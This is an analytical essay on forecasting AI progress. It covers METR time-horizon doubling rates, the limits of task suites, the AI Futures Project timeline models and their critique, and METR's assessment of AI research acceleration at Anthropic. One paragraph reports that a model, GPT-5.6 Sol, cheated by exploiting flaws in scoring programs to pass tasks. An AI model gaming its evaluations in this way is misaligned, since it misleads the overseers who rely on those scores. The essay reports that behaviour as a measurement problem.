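The work-year dates span 26 months. Some of the uncertainty around each date is ordinary statistical error. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the work-year date between April 2028 and May 2029. The starting value is also uncertain, and if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 6 hours or 24, every date in the table shifts by one doubling time. More tasks and more models would reduce both errors.

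More data of the same kind wouldn't settle which row to use, because the choice depends on what one thinks has been driving progress. Choosing 196 days assumes that the speed-up since 2024 was temporary, while choosing 89 days assumes that it was a lasting change in the trend. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* takes a position in between. It estimates recent growth at about 10x a year, up from 3.3x, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. Epoch AI expected post-training to reach much the same limit around the end of 2026. If the horizon doubled every 89 days until then and every 196 days afterwards, it would reach a work-year in December 2028. That date depends on a claim about training budgets, which METR's data don't cover.

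Doubling times estimated over short periods are also unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) calculated a doubling time of around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer run, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Five months later, with a few more models, METR's fit from 2024 onwards gave 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones.

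Changing the tasks had a surprisingly large effect. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, though both fits used mostly the same models. At 165 days, the trend reaches the work-year in June 2029 instead of September 2028. METR attributed the change to a slightly different distribution of difficulty in the new tasks, which it called a natural consequence of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". There is no agreed list of all software tasks from which to draw a fair sample, so the task mix is also a judgement. It affects the trend, but the intervals don't account for it.

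Fitting a straight line through the logarithms also involves a judgement that every doubling of human time is an equal step. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by re-analysing results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He replaced METR's assumption of a straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted results better on data held out from the fit.

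That finding could undermine the fast doubling times in the table, because models crossed most of the easy stretch in 2024, but it doesn't explain the acceleration. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 6 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of an hour, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within the following year. Those last two points alone imply a doubling time of just under 100 days.

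GPT-6 Astra, released seven months after the starting point, provides a rough test of the three rows. For that date, the 196-day line gives 25 hours, the 131-day line 36 and the 89-day line 62. A working week is about 40 hours. The slowest line now looks too slow, though the new measurement used different tasks. Extending from the new measurement at 110 days per doubling gives a work-month in April 2027 and a work-year in May 2028.

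The same arithmetic gives 80% horizons of about 30, 90 and 450 hours at the end of 2027 on the slow, middle and fast lines. It starts from 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview at the beginning of April 2026 and assumes that 80% horizons double as fast as 50% ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours for the same model, which would raise all three estimates by about 30%. The fast estimate is 15 times the slow one, for a forecast less than two years ahead. The 80% band for the largest training run two years ahead covered a factor of nine, even though it also allowed for random shocks.

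### The ceiling of the test

To measure a model's horizon well, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually completes and plenty that it usually fails. It had too few of the second kind for Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR called 16 hours "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". METR's interval for Mythos Preview's horizon, from 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings, which is almost a year of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as "nearly saturated".

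This problem affects the 80% horizon less, since that horizon was only about three hours for the same model and the suite has more tasks of that length. The 80% horizon is therefore the better quantity to forecast for now. The curve fitted above for Mythos Preview would put its 99% horizon at about four minutes, but that estimate is unreliable. Measuring the 99% horizon directly would require some 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could not reach 99%.

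Long tasks are also expensive to time. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take 8 hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest. Timing three people on each of twenty month-long tasks would take 60 months of skilled labour, and the best models might double their horizon before the work was finished. Estimating avoids this expense, but it makes the chart's vertical axis depend partly on people's guesses about how long work would take. If they overestimate long tasks by 50%, the horizon of any model near the top will be 50% too long.

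Cheating causes an even larger problem. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026 METR reported three 50% horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depending on how it counted such runs: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. Treating the runs as failures lowers the horizon, and treating them as successes raises it. The lowest and highest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. A better statistical fit can't resolve this, because someone first has to decide whether a model that could have done the task honestly, but didn't, has the ability the horizon is supposed to measure.

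Even the 80% question may be hard to resolve. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers public models, and METR warns that it may publish a model's measurement some time after release or not at all. At the end of 2027, the best system may have no published measurement or may be unreleased. Forecasters would need to agree beforehand on which task suite counts, which models qualify and how to treat cheating.

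### A second series from cyber-security

If the acceleration since 2024 came from METR's choice of tasks, a series built on other tasks should not show it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measures the length of the cyber-security tasks that models can complete, again in human working time. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months, a slower rate than any of the three in METR's January release.

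The slower rate did not last. By May 2026, when the institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newest models were doing better on its cyber tasks than the earlier trend implied. The institute also estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months (about 128 days), very close to METR's doubling time for 50% horizons since 2023. A 4.2-month doubling time gives an 80% horizon of about 100 hours at the end of 2027.

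The speed-up appears in two sets of tasks that different organisations assembled, which is decent evidence that METR's task mix did not create it. It is weaker evidence that progress has sped up everywhere, because the two organisations test many of the same models and both use tasks with results that a program can check, such as whether a model has broken into a test system. In both series, a rate fitted to data up to the end of 2025 would have been too low as a forecast within months.

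### Tidy tasks and real work

Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so reasoning models improve fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer. METR uses such tasks because it needs to score thousands of attempts. The horizon may therefore measure progress on the kind of work that best suits the training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three metrics, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify. Another test, which gave models no access to external tools, showed no comparable speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

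Naam, an author and investor, makes the strongest version of the objection. He argues that automatic scoring favors clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of ordinary jobs, even in computer science. His main evidence is company data on real tasks, from which he derives 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's series give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

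Part of this gap arises because METR's horizons refer to people who are skilled in general but new to the particular problem, while a company's estimates refer to its own staff, who know the code. Naam reports that METR recognised the difference and that an expert might be as much as ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. METR's earlier tasks were also all self-contained, whereas most projects that take months require working with other people and finding out what they want.

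Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standard it applies to its employees, without relying on time. No model met the standard, including the two that lead the institute's capabilities index.

METR has accepted much of the criticism and changed its tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) already called the restriction to software and research an important limitation. It also tried the method, with less robust data, on other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The November 2026 suite adds tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on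 Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, said the poor results on open-ended work did not surprise him.

Models have made some progress on the judgement tasks. Faisal reports that a year earlier METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design, and that it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But there are few such tasks, and these ratings can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that judgement-laden tasks "are much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR therefore claims only that the exponential trend continues on work that a program can check, and that nobody yet has a comparable trend for other work.

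For a forecaster, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is constant. If real tasks always lag test tasks by a factor of 33, the two horizons grow at the same rate and every date moves later by five doublings. At 131 days each, that delays the work-year horizon from September 2028 to about July 2030. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, the trend on test tasks overstates both the length of the horizon on real work and its growth rate, so no fixed correction will work. Four months of data from one company can't establish that. They do show that anyone who wants to turn a time horizon into a date for the automated coder has to assume how long a horizon would be enough and how far real work lags behind the tests, because METR's measurements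 don't supply either.

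## Models that turn trends into arrival dates

To get a date out of a trend, a forecaster has to add a threshold at which the milestone counts as reached and a rule for how the trend continues until then. If time horizons double at a constant rate, the arithmetic is short. With a horizon of $H_0$ today, a threshold of $H^*$ and $T$ months per doubling, the wait in months is

$$T \log_2 \frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

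METR's tests supply $H_0$ and $T$, but the choice of $H^*$ and the assumption that $T$ stays constant are judgements. Most of the disagreement between published models comes from these two judgements.

### Thresholds from the human brain

Early models set the threshold in compute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a report that became known as *Biological Anchors*. In it she estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution, and when a developer could afford it. Nobody knew the amount, so she used six estimates from biology, called anchors. The lowest was based on the computation a human brain performs by age 32, which is about 10²⁴ FLOP if the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The highest was the computation performed by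 all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Of the four in between, one was based on the size of the human genome and three on the compute needed to train a neural network about as large as the brain.

Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them with projections of chip prices, budgets and algorithmic progress. This gave a median of 2050, according to the review of earlier methods in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

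The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, but the date depends on the logarithm of the threshold. Compute that grows 5x a year crosses the whole range in 24 years, and effective compute that grows 30x a year crosses it in under 12. If growth slowed to 2x a year, the crossing would take 56 years. So a forecaster can be extremely unsure how much compute is needed and still say something useful about the century, though not about the decade. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that Cotra's method can bound the date but not pinpoint it.

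Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, partly because she had somewhat lowered her bar for transformative AI. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based requirement and added the effect of AI on the speed of AI research. With his original settings, it gave 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data on compute and algorithms, both of which grew faster than Davidson expected, bring the model's median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

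### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superhuman within two years. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have since published a new timelines model and revised it several times. The model mainly tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It projects the leading company's chips and staff, calculates how much software progress they would produce, and updates effective compute. Better AI then speeds up the coding part of research, which raises effective compute further. The automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level.

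The December 2025 version defined the milestone more exactly than as a choice between engineers and AI. An automated coder must let a company with no human coders move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's compute.

To find the required level, the authors extended METR's time-horizon trend to a length that they guessed would be enough. They did not simply extend a straight line, for three reasons:

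- Growth in compute, staff and investment will probably slow, which bends the trend down.
- AI that helps with AI research bends it up.
- Each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the one before, which also bends it up.

The arrival date depends heavily on how the horizon is assumed to grow. Kokotajlo's settings put the automated coder in about 2029. When he made the horizon grow at a constant exponential rate and changed nothing else, the date moved to 2034. With a constant rate and the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, it was 2030.

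The authors run the model many times, drawing parameter values from probability distributions, and the resulting dates form the forecast. They acknowledge that only some of these values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

### How long a horizon is enough

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explained that their dates had moved earlier partly because Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one. He made the cut because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because he had a new measurement of the threshold. Dividing the threshold by three removes $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling.

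He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland settled on 4.5. That change was better supported, since METR's January release showed a faster trend and new models had followed it. Extrapolating from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026, with a constant doubling time and 2,000 working hours to the year, shows the size of both changes.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
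|---|---|---|
| Three years | April 2031 | November 2029 |
| One year | July 2030 | May 2029 |

Kokotajlo's published median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both dates are earlier than those in the matching corner cells of the table because the trend in his model also steepens over time.

A factor of three is small compared with the range that informed people have considered. For *AI 2027*, Lifland required a horizon of ten years, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic required six weeks. Their milestone was a "superhuman coder", which also had to be much faster and cheaper than a person. Those thresholds are 6.3 doublings apart, or more than two years at the 4.5 months per doubling they assumed. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether the required horizon was one month or 100 years. Those are ten doublings apart, which would take almost three and a half years even at the fast rate.

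By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had gone further, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and "even unclear whether any finite value would". A model might pass METR's well-defined tasks at any length while the company still needed its engineers to work out what to build. In that case, no value of $H^*$ would be correct in the formula at the start of this section.

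### Coding uplift and revenue

The August version therefore offers two other ways to set the required level. The authors prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they track the uplift minus one and assume that it grows exponentially. In their simple form of the method, the wait is

$$T \log_2 \frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}$$

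where $u_0$ is today's uplift, $u^*$ is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives and $T$ is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x, 20x and five months. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, and so he gets May 2028.

The threshold matters less here than it did for horizons. Using the full model's median requirement of 32x instead of 20x delays the date by only three and a half months. But the method also depends on today's uplift, which is poorly known. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. It comes from an experiment whose results METR thought were biased downwards. Answers in an internal survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4x, but he suspects that employees overestimate. With his other two numbers unchanged, 1.04x gives April 2030 and 4x gives September 2027. The method moves much of the uncertainty from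 the threshold to the starting point, which is an improvement because researchers can measure the starting point.

Revenue is the third option. The December post crudely extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1x annually, until it reaches $100 trillion, most of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. Nobody knows what level of revenue would mark the arrival of AGI, but because the projected growth is exponential, lowering the threshold to $10 trillion would bring the date forward by only about 20 months. The greater weakness is the assumption that revenue will keep quadrupling every year for six years. The authors note that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

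All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. The agreement is some evidence of that, but the methods are not independent. They differ only in how they set the effective compute required, and they share the rest of the model, including its projections of chips and software progress. The same three people also chose the parameters. The agreement suggests that the compute threshold is not wildly off, but an error in the shared part of the model would affect all three dates.

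The authors' final forecasts, which include their own adjustments, differ much more than the methods do.

| Forecaster | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's 80% interval covers a little over three years and Lifland's covers 43 years, although they built the model together and discuss the same evidence. Their 10% dates are five months apart, and most of the disagreement is about how late the milestone could be. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown that governments or companies might choose.

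### A curve that reaches infinity

The model behind *AI 2027* was the subject of a sharp public argument. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined its code and equations in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He mainly criticized the faster-than-exponential ("superexponential") curve, to which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40%.

On this curve every doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for $n$ doublings is a geometric series:

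$$T_0 + 0.9\,T_0 + 0.9^2\,T_0 + \dots = T_0\,\frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9}$$

As $n$ grows, the sum approaches $10\,T_0$, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the starting date. After that, the formula gives complex numbers. The table compares the waiting times with those on an ordinary exponential, starting from the model's horizon of 15 minutes and leaving out any extra speed-up from AI research.

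| Threshold | Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One work-year | 58 months | 34 months |
| Ten work-years | 73 months | 37 months |
| A trillion work-years | 238 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, the threshold and the starting horizon hardly affect the arrival date. As titotal pointed out, the horizon would become infinite on the same day even if it started at a nanosecond. The curve also rises implausibly fast near the end, going from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks, which is less time than a large training run takes.

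This matters more because the 10% did not come from data. titotal found no explanation for the figure and no uncertainty range around it, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. If each doubling were 8% shorter than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 56 months. If each were 5% shorter, it would take 90 months. A later version of the model put a range on the figure.

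He then showed how little the data constrained the shape of the trend. He fitted two three-parameter curves to the 11 measurements METR had at the time. Both grow faster than an exponential and fit the points about equally well, but one reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months at that date. He went on to draw six curves, each with a plausible rationale. Depending on the curve and the threshold, superhuman coders arrived in under a year, in ten years or never. He endorsed none of the curves and advised readers to look for plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

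The AI Futures Project replied in full in December with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which conceded several errors. The largest was in how the code calculated the speed of AI research between the present and the arrival of superhuman coders. At the halfway point, the code had AI speeding up research about threefold instead of the intended 1.9 times. Run backwards, it also gave past speed-ups below 1, which would mean AI had once slowed research down. Correcting this made the median arrival date nine months later. All the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, along with some small ones of the authors' own, moved Lifland's median on this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

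The authors defended the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. Their main argument is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, because METR measures horizons in human working time. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must eventually grow faster than an exponential, because an exponential never reaches infinity. They also argued that doublings get easier as tasks get longer. Going from one minute to two takes new specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes more of the same skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over between long tasks.

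The reply answers the nanosecond objection fairly well. If the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, a lower starting horizon should mean a longer first doubling. Under that assumption, a model that starts at 15 nanoseconds has a first doubling time of about 16 years and needs some 160 years to reach 15 minutes, so the starting point does matter.

The argument from infinity is weaker support for a date because it shows only that growth must speed up eventually, if an AI that outdoes people at tasks of every length ever exists. The speed-up could begin at a horizon of a month or a century. Lifland tried to narrow down when it would begin by estimating how much harder various jumps in task length are, without first working out what his answers implied for the curve. One comparison implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last, and another implied 30%.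 He called this weak evidence and kept a median of 8% for the new model.

The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data, and said it would have been happy to publish that part of the critique itself. It defended its model by arguing that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, and that intuition with a model is better.

### Uncertainty about parameters and about the model

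The dispute involves two kinds of uncertainty that a published interval can blur. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a number inside an agreed equation, such as whether the doubling time is 4 months or 5.5. A forecaster can turn it into a distribution of dates by drawing many values and running the equation for each. Model-form uncertainty is doubt about the equation itself. Varying the doubling time of a constant exponential will never produce a curve that goes to infinity in finite time or one that levels off. The distribution includes those possibilities only if the forecaster also runs the rival equations and gives each a weight.

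The *AI 2027* model went some way towards weighting rival growth curves. It gave 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth slower than an exponential, with most of the rest on the exponential. Such weights are hard to ground in evidence, and they can change the forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks the automated coder has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if doublings keep getting easier, and a 20% chance if they don't. Giving the first possibility a weight of 45% makes the overall chance 47%, while a weight of 90% makes it 74%. Past data can shift the weights only if the curves fit them differently. Where two curves fit equally well, as titotal's did, the data leave the forecaster's initial weights unchanged.

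Changing the form of a model can shift its forecast more than new evidence does. Between the *AI 2027* model and its successor, the central date for superhuman coders moved from January 2027 to December 2031, with superexponential growth in both. The AI Futures Project attributes about one year of the shift to revised parameters. About two years came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before the milestone, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns to software research. Another year came from lower projections of compute and staff, and another from including the compute that experiments need. The new evidence, slower-than-expected growth in 80% horizons, accounted for only 0.6 years. Readers could not have known from the first model's interval that its developers would soon prefer a different equation.

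Lifland adjusts his models' results by hand to account for what the models leave out. In December 2025 his model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90% date of 2062. He published mid-2032 and 2085 instead, mostly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the earlier model and thinks it improved the forecast. This seems sensible, but the size of the adjustment is a guess, because nobody has written equations for the factors it covers.

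METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) concluded that the AI Futures results are "fairly robust to simplifications", so the date does not seem to depend on the AI Futures model's added complexity. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, METR's model predicts that by 2035 AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development, and research output will be 300 to 3,000 times higher. Software efficiency could improve by a factor of anywhere from a thousand to a hundred million over the same period. The predicted dates were most sensitive to how quickly returns to software research diminish and how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. However, both models assume that effective compute drives automation, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

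Sarma and colleagues want influential models to undergo the kind of adversarial testing that climate and macroeconomic models get, done by institutions independent of the companies whose future is at stake. The *AI 2027* model was instead tested by a physicist working in his spare time, who found an error that shifted its forecast by nine months. Its authors paid him $500.

New measurements could eventually settle the shape of the curve, since the rival curves separate within a few years. But in December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR might have stopped measuring horizons by 2027 because of the cost of long tasks. Forecasters would then be unable to tell whether the horizon was heading for infinity or still doubling at a steady pace. He would rather extrapolate coding uplift, which depends much less on the shape of the curve. That would require a good study of engineers inside AI companies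 about every six months, and no such series existed.

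## Evidence from inside AI companies in 2026

METR staff did a similar study in the autumn of 2026. They spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, asking whether the company was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from its own AI. The answer matters because extending an old growth rate past a trend break gives the wrong arrival date.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

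METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of its findings. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 of Anthropic's staff and analysed its internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and surveys of how much staff thought AI sped them up. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

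METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some of METR's team disagreed.

The main measurement behind this is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

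METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. On that guess, AI alone makes progress $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$ times as fast as before. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. The forecast for the largest training run of 2028 therefore need not change, but Anthropic now gets more capability from each year of compute growth.

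Anthropic's staff reported much bigger effects on their own work. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR found these answers hard to interpret. Even if they were accurate, 12 times the productivity need not mean 12 times the progress, because research also needs chips for experiments. If progress is proportional to research labour raised to a fixed power, that power must be about 0.21 for 12 times the labour to yield 1.7 times the progress. Doubling labour again would then speed up progress by only 16%.

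In the uplift method that the AI Futures Project published in August, however, the forecast date depends directly on self-reports. Replacing the 4x from Anthropic's earlier survey with 12x, and starting from November, moves Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder from September 2027 to about March 2027. I would not put much weight on that date, since the 12x came from an informal poll of enthusiastic users.

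### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to state its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and the conclusions did depend on it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report with Anthropic's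 own analysis in the coming weeks.

Before November, Anthropic had published lower figures. In the public version of its August risk report, it wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

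The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks) gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's estimate of 1.9x came only six weeks later, and that the system card for a Haiku model had given about 1.7x. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.) The rise from 1.7x to 1.9x came from adding a few data points for the latest unreleased models to the same kind of chart, so the estimate is still fairly rough.

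Outsiders can check the published figures against one another but cannot check the evidence that persuaded METR most. A probability based on METR's report therefore rests partly on trust in the judgement of a small team. This is some way from Knight's insurer, whose rivals can consult the same fire records. (METR does have a good reputation and no obvious motive to exaggerate.)

### A jump or a lasting change of pace

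One fast year could mean that Anthropic made a single large advance or that it has moved to a faster trend. These lead to very different forecasts, because progress returns to its old pace after a single advance, whereas a faster trend also shortens every remaining step.

The first reading is reasonable if one considers only public models, which show a step up at Mythos, a larger class of model, and otherwise little sign of a change in pace. thezvi argues that this reading fails once one includes the unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had three of these, and finished training one in July, one between August and September, and one between September and October.

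In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fit the points quite well. dprkay worries that METR's own trend lines strongly frame the data, when METR could have left readers to interpret the points themselves, but grants that METR could share almost none of what it saw.

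The table applies these readings to an invented milestone that was four years away in November 2026 at the old pace.

| Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 | Assumption | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | The past year was a single jump | November 2030 |
| 1.3x | Low end of METR's range | December 2029 |
| 1.63x | dprkay's jump and faster slope | April 2029 |
| 2x | METR's central estimate | November 2028 |
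| 3x | High end of METR's range | March 2028 |
| 2x, doubling every year | AI's help with research keeps growing | February 2028 |

The dates span almost three years, although everyone is looking at the same company over the same twelve months. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next year. But it wasn't confident in that assessment, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

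The effect on time horizons could be larger still. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. dprkay reads the faster trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. If Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, the horizon would double every four months at the old rate, growing eightfold in a year, and about every two months at the new rate, growing more than fiftyfold. Answering the question about the end of 2027 requires choosing between those rates and deciding whether unreleased models count.

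Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up from behind. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate may be too high. The implied baseline of 15 points a year does not look especially slow to me, because it is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the public frontier since September 2024, though the two indices may not be comparable. A company that starts below the frontier can still grow faster than the frontier for a while by adopting what others have worked out, but this source of growth ends when it takes the lead.

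Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because money also buys researchers and chips for experiments. If inputs are the cause, the faster pace will last only while spending keeps accelerating.

### How forecasters revised their dates

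The AI Futures Project responded within five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focused on the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, which they define as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expected this in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

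They also estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This milestone is stricter than AGI as Sarma and colleagues define it, so the forecast for the fourth timeline question moved with the others.

In August, Lifland and colleagues had written that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. The METR report was the biggest reason for the revision. They calculated that it implied an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x. Even their most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The report also implied that reality was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

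Most of the methods they used to turn the new evidence into a date are simple extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in "research taste" (judging which ideas are worth pursuing) continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keep changing as they have | Late 2027 |
| AI adds more uplift with each index point, at a steadily rising rate | July or December 2027 |
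| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

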